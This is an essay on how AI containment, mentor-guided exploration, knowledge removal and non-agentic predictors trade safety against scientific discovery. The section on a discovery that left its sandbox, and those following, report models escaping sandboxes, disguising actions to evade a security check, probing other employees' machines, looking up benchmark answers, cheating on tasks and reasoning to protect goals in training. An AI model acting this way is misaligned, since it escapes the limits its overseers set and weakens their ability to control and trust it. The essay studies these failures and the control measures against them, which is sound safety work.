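Discovery doesn't require such thorough exploration, because a laboratory that wants one cure can accept an agent that explores a little and misses some opportunities. One of the three researchers wondered as a child whether he could fly by jumping from high enough, but he never tried. An agent that weighs possible losses against possible gains can also decide not to try something. Cohen and colleagues consider an agent with a safe action that always gives a reward of 0.5 and an unfamiliar action that may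 start giving a reward of 1 at some unknown time, or may never give any. The chance that the unfamiliar action gives a reward at the start is one in four, and a policy of trying it once is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that it will never give a reward rises to 102 in 103. Another attempt is then worth less than 0.46, so the agent stops trying it.

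Kosoy solves this by letting the agent hand some decisions to an adviser. The adviser must never enter a trap, and in every situation must have at least a small chance of taking the best action. The agent acts for itself only when every explanation it still considers plausible implies that the adviser would sometimes take the same action. Otherwise it lets the adviser act and learns from the result. If the number of steps the agent cares about grows 10,000-fold, Kosoy's bound on the number of decisions it hands over grows only about tenfold, and the bound on its average loss per step falls to about a tenth. The proof covers only worlds with a limited number of states, actions and possible explanations.

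The requirement that the adviser sometimes takes the best action excludes discoveries that depend on a step no human would take, but it allows new combinations of familiar steps. A biologist acting as adviser might sometimes choose each step of a long treatment correctly, but almost never all of them in one attempt. An agent that had learned the effects of each step could combine the steps deliberately.

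Cohen, Catt and Hutter propose a similar agent, Mentee, that doesn't need the world to have a limited number of states. It leaves exploration to a mentor, and defers more often when it expects to learn more. In the long run its reward at least matches the mentor's, while the chance that it defers falls to zero. They tested it on a grid of 100 squares, with a mentor that knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee deferred on about 7 per cent of its moves and did better than both the mentor and three agents that explored for themselves. Its exploration is as safe as its mentor, but it may still enter a trap when it acts alone on a mistaken prediction.

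Plaut, Zhu and Russell show in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) that some such assumption about the mentor is unavoidable. In general, an algorithm must either ask for help constantly or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's behaviour belongs to a class that an algorithm could learn in a safe setting, the agent can eventually do nearly as well as the mentor while asking less and less often. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) uses the same model, in which the overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of the chances in each round. Small risks therefore compound over many rounds, so a good average isn't enough.

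Researchers have also recently looked for ways to make agents safe without a mentor. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) lets an agent abstain from acting when it might do irreparable damage. For any fixed pattern of inputs, the agent's average loss compared with the best policy shrinks towards zero. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes agents that assign no single probability to being in a dangerous world, and so plan for the worst. They matched or beat ordinary agents in simulated worlds with traps, but lost substantially more reward in mostly safe worlds because they kept avoiding risks that weren't there.

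Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, make an agent cautious by changing the range of rewards it considers possible. The real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent allows for a reward of −*L*, where *L* is large. Once it has learned to expect high rewards, it has little to gain from anything new and a lot to lose. Suppose its usual methods are worth 0.8, and a new scheme would be worth 1 if it works and −1,000 if it goes wrong. The agent will try the scheme only if

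(1 − *p*) − 1,000*p* > 0.8

where *p* is the probability that it goes wrong. That requires *p* to be below about 1 in 5,000. If the agent's expected reward falls too low, a mentor takes over.

They prove that the agent's reward catches up with that of its best mentor at almost all times. They also prove that the part of the agent that maximises reward never causes an event before a mentor has, if a sufficiently simple program could recognise that event. For example, if the mentors never disable a safety system, the agent won't either, as long as such a program could recognise this. The second result doesn't cover harms that only a more complicated program could recognise.

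This guarantee can also exclude discoveries. A program that checks proofs can recognise the first valid proof of Goldbach's conjecture. If "simple" is broad enough to include that program, the agent can't find the proof on its own before a mentor does. If it isn't, the guarantee doesn't stop the agent from finding the proof, or from causing harms that take an equally complex program to recognise. Ebtekar and Cohen's agent is therefore better suited to reliable work that people already know how to do than to work whose goal is novelty.

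### A short-sighted agent in a sealed room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019; conference version 2020) describes a design that restricts new ideas less. Its agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), is free to maximize its reward, but nothing it does outside its room can increase that reward.

BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator replies with text and a reward between 0 and 1. This continues for a limited number of steps, called an episode, and the agent chooses its actions only to maximise reward within the current episode. If the operator opens the door early, the episode ends and all its remaining rewards are 0. The agent could affect the outside world only through what the operator does after leaving, and by then the episode's rewards are fixed,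 so it gains nothing by seeking power outside.

A second person acts as mentor and chooses the agent's actions for some whole episodes. The chance of this is

min(1, *η* × expected information gain)

where *η* is a constant and the information gain is how much the agent expects the episode to change its probabilities for how the world works and how the mentor behaves. Since the agent starts with a finite amount of uncertainty, there is only a finite amount to learn, and the chance of calling on the mentor falls to zero. Cohen and colleagues prove that the agent's reward eventually at least matches what the mentor would earn. They expect it to do far better, because it would draw every possible conclusion from what it observes.

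The argument for safety has a gap, which the researchers try to close. The agent has to learn what determines its reward, and its experience may fit equally well with the reward being the number the operator types or the number stored in the computer's memory. If it is the stored number, the agent could gain by persuading the operator to arrange for somebody to tamper with the memory later. As long as nobody has tampered with the memory, the agent's observations can't rule out that the stored number is the reward.

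The solution is to give less weight to explanations that need more memory to predict what happens during an episode. An explanation's initial weight is proportional to *β*<sup>*ℓ*</sup>, where *ℓ* is the amount of memory it needs and *β* is between 0 and 1. If *β* is 0.1, an explanation that needs ten extra units of memory starts with one ten-billionth of the weight. The agent only needs to track the room to predict the operator's typing, but to predict whether its actions will lead somebody outside to change the memory, it would also have to track the outside world, which should take more memory.

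Cohen and colleagues assume that this is true of every sufficiently accurate explanation that would give the agent a reason to influence the outside world. They then prove that the probability that the agent will at some point permanently stop using such explanations approaches 1 as *β* gets smaller. Their evidence for the assumption is preliminary. In ten simulated environments, successful neural networks tended to be larger where there was more to keep track of.

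The theorem doesn't establish when the agent becomes safe, so it doesn't cover the early period of learning, which matters most to a laboratory worried about partly trained systems. Cohen and colleagues argue informally that the agent would learn that an open door means no more reward well before it knew enough to make elaborate plans for the outside world. The agent also can't be built as described, because it would have to simulate the entire world and a vast number of alternatives.

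The proof also assumes a perfectly isolated room. The proposed design puts the operator in a glass box surrounded by two layers of near-vacuum and two of concrete, with a metal cage to block radio signals. If the pressure rises in either vacuum, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the structure with the operator inside. The paper also considers whether the operator could send messages by blocking neutrinos, but a person stops only about one neutrino every few years.

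The design allows any discovery that the agent can make from information in the room and express as text. For example, the agent could prove a theorem or find a pattern in measurements that the operator brings in. Cohen and colleagues suggest that, with enough relevant data, it would learn to predict the effects of cancer treatments and could propose groundbreaking research even if its mentor knew little about the subject. The agent can't run a physical experiment during an episode. The staff could run one that it proposed and bring the results to a later episode, but the agent would have no incentive to seek those results, so it would propose useful experiments only if the operator rewarded the proposals immediately.

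The operator's judgement therefore limits which discoveries are reliable. The agent earns its reward by being convincing, so it has a reason to be correct only where the operator can tell the difference. An operator with a proof checker can tell whether a theorem has been proved, but probably can't tell whether a claim about a new drug is correct. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the operator could ask for the best objections to a proposal in the next episode, and become a better judge over many rounds. They think deception can be fixed because the agent isn't seeking anything in the outside world. But such an agent also doesn't care whether its drug poisons people, and the laboratory's staff would discover that mistake only after somebody had used the drug.

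They also consider that the agent might resort to blackmail, threatening to cause damage outside unless the operator gives it a high reward. They argue that the operator could defeat the threat by leaving the room and doing nothing, because the agent can act outside only through the operator. This works as long as the operator can tell which of the agent's suggestions are dangerous, or is willing to ignore all of them.

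*MONA* (2025) applies a similar idea to practical reinforcement learning. In ordinary training, a model learns to take steps that lead to high reward later, so it may learn to take a step whose only purpose is to make cheating possible afterwards. MONA trains the model only on the immediate reward for each step. That reward includes an overseer's judgement of how helpful the step will be in the future, so the model can still make good long-term plans without learning from how they turn out. In research, though, the most valuable step may be one whose purpose only the model understands, and the overseer would have no reason to approve it.

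## Isolation and restricted knowledge in practice

Containing an AI system means withholding something that might have helped it make a discovery, such as internet access or knowledge of biology. How much this hinders discovery depends on what the laboratory withholds. The most ambitious proposals would withhold nearly everything, including any knowledge of computers or of the people who built the system.

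### Raising a system in a simulated world

Jacob Cannell (2022), in *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need*, proposed raising AI agents in simulated worlds that he calls simboxes. The simplest would be a text adventure run by a language model, and later ones would look more like the video game Minecraft. The agents would spend their whole lives inside, with no computers and no word for computation. A system of magic would replace technology. It would be difficult enough to reward research and powerful enough to include something like nuclear weapons, so developers could see what an agent does once it can destroy its world.

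The case for this starts with how engineers usually make things safe. They build something, watch it fail and try again. *A way to make solving alignment 10.000 times easier* gives the example of SpaceX, whose first three rocket launches failed before the fourth succeeded. Repeated testing works less well on an AI system that knows about the tests, because a system with harmful aims would have a reason to behave well until they were over. An agent that doesn't know it is being watched has no such reason, so its behaviour is better evidence of its aims. If it turns on the other characters, the developers can stop the simulation and change the design.

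Cannell adds that ignorance keeps the agents weak. He imagines raising a genius such as Einstein in a village around 400 BC, and thinks the child would most likely become a farmer, or at best a Pythagoras or a Plato. He accepts that a moderately superhuman system that had read the internet and knew it was in a simulation might be hard to contain, and advises against trying.

*A way to make solving alignment 10.000 times easier* predicts that religion will cause more trouble than escape. An agent that believes a god will judge it after death has the same reason to fake good behavior as one that knows it is being tested. The paper therefore proposes a scripture for the simulated world, which says that the creator promises no afterlife and looks in only once every 500 years, to find inspiration.

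A language model would also need a great deal of training text. The essay proposes paying people to write the world's texts with help from language models, and having three others check each piece. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained fairly small models on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words), or roughly 400 billion words. Someone who wrote 1,000 words a day, 250 days a year, would need about 1.6 million years to produce that much. Language models could write it far faster, but they were trained on the modern internet and might introduce modern ideas.

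Old books are a cheaper source of training data with restricted knowledge. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a model trained on historical text and a way to check such models for later knowledge, using 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. If a model can answer questions about an event after its cutoff date, modern text must have leaked into its training data. The paper also finds that models' ability to predict text starts to decline around the cutoff instead of failing all at once. A model trained only on historical text would know nothing about modern computers but would still know a lot about people.

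An agent in a simbox seems unlikely to discover anything useful outside it. It might work out the laws of magic, but nothing in its world has any bearing on the disease the laboratory wants to cure. Cannell mainly wants to test designs, which consist of a network's structure and the way it learns. Once a design had passed, developers would use it to train a new system on real data, ideally adding only one training run. But the system that looked for the cure would not be the one that passed the tests, and its different training could have given it different aims.

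Alternatively, the staff could let the tested agent out and teach it biology. They would then face the first half of Benson-Tilsen's dilemma, because the agent would gain its new understanding in use. Suppose it had behaved well in a million randomly chosen situations. If its chance of misbehaving in each were 3 in a million, it would have had only a 5 per cent chance of such a perfect record:

(1 − 0.000003)<sup>1,000,000</sup> ≈ e<sup>−3</sup> ≈ 0.05

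So the staff could be fairly confident that the true rate was lower, but only for situations chosen in the same way, and none of those contained a computer. A commenter on *A way to make solving alignment 10.000 times easier* likewise objects that the tests reveal little about what the system will do once it encounters programming. The essay concedes that the change of world could cause unexpected problems, and that an agent might want revenge on learning that its makers had deceived it and shut down its predecessors. To guard against revenge, it proposes mistreating agents inside the simulation and keeping only designs that stay loyal. Another commenter calls the whole plan potentially very unethical, because a thinking being raised in a false world and then taken out of it could never have given informed consent.

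### Inputs that would fit any universe

The AI safety researcher davidad proposes a stricter way to keep a system ignorant in *Side-channels*. Developers would give the training process only inputs that would be just as likely in a universe where octopus-like minds had built the AI and atoms followed different laws. By Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change beliefs,

odds after seeing the inputs = odds before × *P*(inputs | our world) / *P*(inputs | the other world)

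If the inputs are equally likely in both worlds, the fraction is 1 and the system learns nothing about which world it is in. A program that learns Go by playing against itself meets this condition, because the rules of Go don't depend on chemistry or human psychology.

The system might still learn about the outside from the machine it runs on, for example by timing its own calculations. davidad would remove its access to clocks, networks and sources of randomness, and use memory that corrects its own errors, so that every step of the program follows from the inputs alone. *I've updated towards AI boxing being surprisingly easy* concludes that such a system would have no chance of learning virology unless somebody gave it the data, and that the method does not reduce performance.

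That may be nearly true of computing speed, since davidad expects that removing randomness from training would slow it only slightly. But the restriction on inputs rules out most useful work. Someone designing a faster computer chip has to know which materials conduct electricity and what existing factories can make, and all of that would be different under other laws of physics. The laboratory couldn't even state its problem, because describing a human disease gives information about human biology.

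Mathematics is the main exception. The way primes split, which OpenAI's model used against Erdős's conjecture, would be the same in any universe, and so would the shortest connections in a network. But that model and its relatives had learned from human writing, which is full of information about our world. In Byrnes's made-up figures, about 95 per cent of the doublings in a model's chance of proving a hard theorem came from learning to predict text. A laboratory that followed davidad's rule would have to do without that text and train a prover through practice against a verifier. None of the famous proofs of 2026 came from a system trained that way, so nobody knows how much slower this approach would be.

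Developers may be unwilling to isolate their systems even when the drawbacks are modest. In *Boxing might work but we wont use it* (2023), Beren Millidge writes that he used to be optimistic about containment because it allows many independent safeguards and even a superintelligent system wouldn't know what its guards had prepared. He stopped believing that anyone would use containment well when companies connected their models to the internet almost as soon as they built them, though he had found no new technical objection. He predicted that developers would let systems send requests to the internet even during training.

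### Removing dangerous knowledge

A laboratory could instead leave only the most dangerous knowledge out of a system's training. But this knowledge may be hard to separate from general skill, according to the terrorism journal CTC Sentinel (2026), because a system trained to reason like a PhD chemist will also understand explosives.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI tested something similar on hacking. Its model Kimi K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of an earlier model, K3. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model's ability to exploit software flaws rose steadily with more of this training. Moonshot traced the rise to security material in its general training data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning. It removed both because it planned to let anyone download the model, but kept the ordinary programming tasks.

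Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without the cuts, on an internal test of attacking real software. Each model had three attempts at each task. The version without the cuts solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks and the released model solved 81 per cent. K3 had solved 33.3 per cent, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

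Further training had therefore added 57.2 percentage points, and removing the security material took away 9.5 of them, about a sixth. The rest of the improvement did not depend on material that Moonshot had recognised as being about security. The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but extra attempts could make up for much of that. If all the tasks were equally hard and the attempts independent, the released model would fail a single attempt with probability 0.19<sup>1/3</sup> ≈ 0.57. Five attempts would then give it a success rate of 1 − 0.57<sup>5</sup> ≈ 94 per cent, compared with 90.5 per cent in three attempts for the version that kept the security material. Some tasks are harder than others, so the released model would probably need more than five attempts.

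The cuts don't seem to have done much harm to the model's other abilities. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* gives a score of 65.7 per cent on a general programming test, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4 and ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 58.2. However, measuring the harm would require comparing the two versions of Kimi, and the published account compares them only on hacking.

Removal worked much better in biology, where researchers filtered the data from the start. O'Brien and colleagues wanted models without knowledge related to biological weapons. A program first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list, and in one version a small classifier then checked some of those documents more closely. The stricter version discarded 8.42 per cent of the documents in the main training set. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power used for training.

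The filtered models did much worse on questions about the removed subject, and scored about as badly as chance when they had no list of answers to choose from. The researchers saw no decline in unrelated abilities. The models remained largely ignorant of the subject after 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the kind of text the researchers had removed. Earlier methods of suppressing knowledge had generally failed far sooner.

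Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to remove medical knowledge, a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge, while preserving the neighbouring subject of biology. They removed individual tokens rather than whole documents, because models can learn from brief passages. An early OpenAI model, for example, had picked up basic French from phrases quoted in English documents. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text no better than an ordinary model trained with a seven-thousandth of the computing power. Removing whole documents had a much weaker effect, equivalent to training with a thirtieth of the computing power. The filtered model scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, but its results in biology and other subjects did not noticeably decline.

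A system that ignorant of medicine would be close to useless to the laboratory searching for a cure. These experiments show that developers can remove a model's knowledge of one subject with little effect on others, but this helps only if the discovery doesn't depend on the removed subject. The models were also small, and the researchers tested them on questions with known answers, so they could have missed a decline in the models' ability to find new answers.

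Kimi differs from the biology models in more than subject, because Moonshot cut material only from the later stages of training and tested a skill instead of knowledge. Finding a flaw in a program to attack it is much like finding one to repair it, so ordinary programming practice teaches a good deal of both. By contrast, nobody can work out the result of a particular virus experiment from general principles. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly finds that filtering seems to work better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrow kinds of behaviour.

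Filters also discard a lot of harmless material. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) cites one that caught 98 per cent of its target but was right about only 44 per cent of what it flagged, and so removed more than 8 per cent of the training data. The paper proposes steering dangerous knowledge into a chosen set of parameters during training, then deleting those parameters. This works even when the labels miss many harmful examples.

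Filtering has a weakness that could help the laboratory. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models answered questions about the relevant research well when the prompt included a summary of it. They suggest that a company could keep sensitive knowledge in a database and open it only to users it trusts. The laboratory could likewise train a system without dangerous biology and then supply what each task required. But the staff would have to know what was relevant, and nobody looking for facts about human nerves would have thought to include the anatomy of squid. A system with internet access could also look up what the filter had removed.

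### Working out what was withheld

A system that is good at discovery may be able to reconstruct withheld knowledge. Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, tested this with 20 well-known methods from computer science. They trained models with 4 to 12 billion parameters to stop recalling these methods, one at a time, then set programming problems that required an equally efficient method. The models could run code and revise their answers.

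Without hints, the three models between them recovered 11 of the 20 methods. Simpler methods were easier to recover. The table shows how often one model, Gemma-4-12B, succeeded with no hint, with a general hint and with a step-by-step explanation.

| Method | No hint | General hint | Step-by-step explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dijkstra's method for shortest routes | 88.3% | 95.3% | 100% |
| Bellman–Ford, for routes where some links have negative length | 34.4% | 81.2% | 96.1% |
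| Strassen's method for multiplying matrices | 0% | 0% | 88.3% |

Zhao and colleagues treat the unaided results as a rough upper limit on what these models could have invented, because traces of the methods probably remained. That limit doesn't apply to the best models of 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra, which found the spanning-tree algorithm, would presumably have much less trouble with methods that people discovered long ago.

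Withholding knowledge therefore becomes less effective as a system gets better at discovery, at least where the system can work out the missing facts by reasoning alone. It should work longest for facts that only an experiment can reveal, provided the system can't run experiments or read about them. But the laboratory would have to supply those same facts for the system to find a cure.

*Unlearning as Ablation* (2025) suggests a test of discovery in which researchers remove a known result from a model, along with everything that reveals it, and check whether the model can derive it again from permitted assumptions and tools. A laboratory could use the same test to find out which withheld knowledge a system would eventually work out for itself.

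### A discovery that left its sandbox

The best-documented failure of isolation involves the model that disproved the unit distance conjecture. OpenAI had built it to work on its own for long periods and was using it internally, with monitoring, when it entered the public challenge on training small language models and found its improved schedule. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on the company's internal messaging service, but the challenge's instructions were to submit work to a public website, and the model followed those. The sandbox was supposed to prevent this, but the model spent an hour looking for a weakness, found one and published its results.

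OpenAI quickly withdrew the entry, but other participants had already seen it, and six later records cite it. The leak did no obvious harm and probably sped up research a little. Containment still failed completely, because nobody could take back what the others had learned.

Another incident involved no conflicting instructions. The model was working on a problem that other systems had already solved, and it tried to obtain their private solutions. When a security check blocked it, the model disguised what it was doing to get past the check. It explained this openly in its written reasoning and its comments to the user.

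After incidents like these, OpenAI paused access to the model, turned the failures into new tests, and trained the model to do better on them. It also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and that training against this kept the model within its limits for longer. A new monitor reviews all the model's steps together and can pause the work and alert the user, because steps that are acceptable individually can add up to something nobody would have approved.

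OpenAI tested the new monitoring by replaying a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The monitoring caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged those it missed to be minor. In one missed case, the model explored other machines without good reason and tried unsuccessfully to get into some that belonged to other employees. In another, it tried to stop every process it had permission to stop, but the command timed out. OpenAI then restored limited access, and by July 2026, several weeks later, it had not seen the model get around the safeguards in any serious way.

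### Whether persistence caused both

OpenAI writes that the persistence that makes such models useful "also gives them more opportunities to take unwanted actions". This could mean simply that longer tasks leave more time for something to go wrong. If a model had a one in a thousand chance of an unwanted action in each hour, the risk over one hour would be 0.1 per cent, and over a week of continuous work it would be

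1 − 0.999<sup>168</sup> ≈ 15 per cent

A system that works for longer runs more risk in this sense, even if it has no particular tendency to push against its limits. A laboratory can reduce the risk by checking the system more often or by making each hour of work safer.

The sandbox incident suggests a closer connection, in which the persistence that keeps a model working on a research problem also keeps it trying to get past a safeguard. OpenAI's evidence for this is that earlier, less persistent models gave up on publishing. But those models may also have been less able to find the weakness, and OpenAI doesn't describe an experiment that varied only persistence.

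The model persisted both in its research and in getting around the sandbox, but it had already made its discovery when it started looking for a way out, so the escape contributed nothing to the result. The earlier disproof apparently required no escape either. A model that kept trying when its training method failed, but stopped at barriers its makers had put there, could have made the same discoveries. It is difficult to train a model to distinguish these two kinds of obstacle, because a bug and an access restriction can both appear as an error message. Training that rewards a model for getting past bugs may well teach it to get past access restrictions too.

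OpenAI's later training suggests that developers can teach this distinction at least partly. To measure how much, if at all, that training reduces the model's ability to make discoveries, OpenAI would have to compare its results on the same open problems before and after the training. It has published no such comparison. If the retrained model discovered just as much, that would suggest developers can curb the persistence that got the model out without losing the persistence that research needs.

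The case is also a poor test of strict isolation, because the sandbox was ordinary software around a model doing everyday work for a company. Constantin reports that Kimi K3 got out of a test sandbox in August 2026 and looked up a benchmark's answers online. Both incidents show that commonly used sandboxes can fail to contain current models. The theorem on boxed agents assumes something closer to a machine with no outside connection, which neither incident involved.

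### How other new models behave

A system may also behave differently because it knows it is in training. In October 2026 the AI safety laboratory Apollo Research reported that the model GLM-5.3 sometimes reasons, without prompting, about how its actions in training will shape future models. The model seemed to be protecting goals it thought its developers wanted, but Apollo warned that a model could protect bad goals by the same reasoning. This supports part of the argument for sealed worlds, since a model that knew nothing about training would have more difficulty planning around it.

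Developers can also withhold a badly behaved system from the public. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, after it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. The public lost any discoveries it might have made, though perhaps only briefly, because OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

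GPT-6.2 Astra is the best evidence that a model can be good at discovery and still behave well. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker of how often AI agents cheat on tasks in 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra, the model behind the spanning-tree algorithm, cheated least, in 0.8 per cent of runs. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1 per cent and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 per cent. Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in more than half of their runs.

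These figures are evidence against the idea that a model must cheat a lot to discover anything. They don't show that a company can reduce cheating without losing discoveries, because the models come from companies that differ in skill and in how much they spend on safety. Suppose company A could release a model that solves 50 research problems and cheats in 10 per cent of runs, or a safer version that solves 45 and cheats in 5 per cent. Company B is further ahead, and can choose between a model that solves 70 problems and cheats in 4 per cent of runs, and a safer version that solves 60 and cheats in 1 per cent. If A releases its first model and B its second, B's model will both solve more problems and cheat less, even though each company's safer version solves fewer problems than its other model.

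The tracker also includes only models that people outside the companies can test, and GPT-6.1 Astra was never released to the public. If companies hold back their worst-behaved models, the tracked models will look better than systems still in training. Benson-Tilsen's argument is about partly trained systems, but a released model has already been through most of its safety training.

An average cheating rate of 0.8 per cent can also hide a much higher rate in one scenario. If Gray Swan ran all 25 scenarios equally often, GPT-6.2 Astra could have cheated in 20 per cent of the runs of one and never in the others. Even if the rate were the same in every scenario, a laboratory that gave the model 100 independent tasks would have about a 55 per cent chance of at least one case of cheating (1 − 0.992<sup>100</sup>). The tracker also measures only the model's tendencies. The UK AI Security Institute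 found the same model highly capable of attacking computer networks when asked to, so its good record depends on those tendencies and not on a lack of ability.

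## Systems designed to explain without acting

A laboratory that relies on a capable model's good behaviour has to trust that model's tendencies, since the model could do harm if they changed. Some researchers would rather build a system that explains or predicts without trying to cause any particular outcome, and let people decide what to do with its answers.

### How Scientist AI forms theories

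*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes the most detailed design of this kind, called Scientist AI. The paper argues that an AI system can escape human control only if it combines intelligence, the means to act and goals. Scientist AI would have intelligence but no goals, and it could do almost nothing except state probabilities.

One part of the design, the world model, proposes theories that explain the data it has. As in Solomonoff induction, a shorter theory starts with more weight, which the world model then multiplies by how probable the theory makes the data:

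weight of a theory ∝ 2<sup>−length</sup> × *P*(data | theory)

Suppose theory A of a disease takes 100 bits to state and theory B takes 105. A starts with 2<sup>5</sup> = 32 times the weight of B. If the laboratory's measurements are 64 times as probable under B as under A, B ends up with two thirds of their combined weight and A with one third.

The other part, the inference machine, answers questions by taking a weighted average of the theories' predictions. If theory A predicts a 1 per cent chance that a new drug will harm patients and theory B predicts 40 per cent, the answer is 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 40 ≈ 27 per cent. An ordinary neural network might learn only theory A, because training does not require it to retain a rival explanation, and would then report a risk of 1 per cent.

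Nobody can list every possible theory, so a neural network learns to propose theories in proportion to their weights. The inference machine is also a network, and it can practise on examples that the world model generates. Bengio and colleagues compare this with the board game Go, whose rules fit on a page of code although playing well takes a huge amount of calculation. A short description of how the world works could likewise generate as many practice examples as the developers' computing budget allowed.

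People would have written much of the data, and a system that imitated them might also imitate their goals and lies. Scientist AI therefore treats a statement in a paper as evidence that somebody wrote it, and uses its other information to estimate separately whether the statement is true.

The network that proposes theories produces most of the new understanding, and does so during training. This is the side of Benson-Tilsen's dilemma that he finds most suspicious. But the design is also close to the harmless search program he hoped for, because the data are fixed before the search begins, so nothing the system does to the outside world can make a theory fit them better.

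### Why more computation might make it safer

Bengio and colleagues expect Scientist AI to become safer as its computing power grows. A system that maximises reward may need a lot of computation before it discovers that it can tamper with the reward, so making it more powerful can make it more dangerous. Scientist AI's training objective has only one best solution, which is the probabilities that follow from the data and the starting weights. More computation should bring its answers closer to those probabilities.

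This guarantee holds only in the limit. Before then, the world model may have missed the right theory. Bengio and colleagues compare the search to a nearly blind person using an altimeter to look for every mountain in the world, who can never be sure of having found them all. If a theory C is missing from the world model, deserves 90 per cent of the weight and gives the drug a 95 per cent chance of causing harm, then including it would raise the answer from 27 per cent to 0.1 × 27 + 0.9 × 95 ≈ 88 per cent.

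A partly trained Scientist AI could have no goals and still badly underestimate the danger of a drug, because it hadn't yet made the discovery that would reveal that danger. One suggested way to reduce this problem is to give the system every theory that human scientists have proposed, but this would help little with a disease that no existing theory explains.

### Choosing experiments

Computation also can't separate theories that fit the data equally well. In the earlier example of a gene and a misfolded protein, only an experiment could show which caused the other. Scientist AI would look for an experiment whose result it expects to reduce its uncertainty the most:

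expected gain = uncertainty about the result − average uncertainty about the result if one knew the right theory

In that example, activating the gene gave a 90 per cent chance of finding the misfolded protein in a cell under one theory and 50 per cent under the other. With the two theories equally likely, the overall chance is 70 per cent, which leaves 0.88 bits of uncertainty about the result. For someone who knew the right theory, the uncertainty would be 0.47 bits under the first and 1 bit under the second, an average of 0.73. Each cell therefore provides about 0.15 bits towards the one bit needed to choose between the theories.

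People would run the experiment and add the results to the data, and the cycle would repeat. This keeps the equipment out of the system's hands, but the system would still choose experiments to reduce its own uncertainty. Bengio and colleagues recognise that a system might do this by tampering with the source of the information. They would exclude such tampering from the experiments it can consider, and have it reason about an imagined world that its own computations can't affect. Seeking information alone also wouldn't rule out harmful experiments, such as deliberately infecting healthy people, which might be very informative. They propose a guardrail, another copy of Scientist AI that estimates the harm an answer could do and withholds the answer if the risk is too high.

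### The 2026 safety case

LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio launched in June 2025 (LawZero, 2025), has since developed the idea into a formal argument. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue that training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor, even partway through. They mainly require that training never reward or select a predictor for what happens when people use its answers, a condition they call consequence invariance.

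Under this requirement, a laboratory's staff could add the results of a drug trial to the data for the next version of the system. But they could not test several versions in the clinic and keep the one whose suggestions had cured the most patients, because that would mean choosing a predictor based on its effects on the world.

The formal definition of consequence invariance requires, roughly, that futures which are interchangeable under the starting assumptions receive the same treatment. To illustrate this, Bengio and colleagues describe a marker that starts at 0 on a line and moves one place left or right at each step. If a published forecast gives a move to the right a chance between 25 and 75 per cent, that becomes the actual chance, so a forecaster could steer the marker and still be accurate. To bring it to 5, the forecaster would give a move to the right a 75 per cent chance whenever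 the marker was below 5, and a 25 per cent chance whenever it was above. Consequence invariance forbids this because left and right are interchangeable, so a forecaster that pushes right at −3 must push left equally hard at 3. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the forecaster could still push the marker back to 0 from both sides, since that treats left and right alike.

Their safety theorem concerns predictors whose answers would raise the chance of a specified disaster by more than a chosen limit, even with the guardrail in place. It groups predictors by how far their answers are from the ideal probabilities. Suppose that among randomly initialised predictors, at most a share *R* of any group is dangerous, and that training multiplies this share by at most *C*. Then at every step of training,

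*P*(the predictor is dangerous) ≤ *C* × *R*

If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million. This bound covers partly trained systems, unlike the argument about unlimited computation. However, the proof takes only a few lines, and the result is useful only if *C* and *R* are small. Bengio and colleagues concede that nobody can compute either directly.

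They expect *R* to be tiny because a disaster would take many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a chatbot gradually damages the mental health of 100 users, and the guardrail would have to wrongly approve 100 messages to each user. If any given mistake appeared in 1 per cent of predictions, and the mistakes were independent, the share of predictions containing all 10,000 mistakes would be 0.01<sup>10,000</sup> = 10<sup>−20,000</sup>. They offer this calculation only to give a sense of scale, and the theorem doesn't assume independence.

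But that number depends mostly on the assumption that errors are independent. A predictor that wrongly believed that flattery is harmless might approve all 10,000 messages because of that one belief, and if 1 per cent of predictors held it, the share would be 1 per cent. A system that makes discoveries is especially prone to such linked errors, because a new idea affects its answers to many questions at once.

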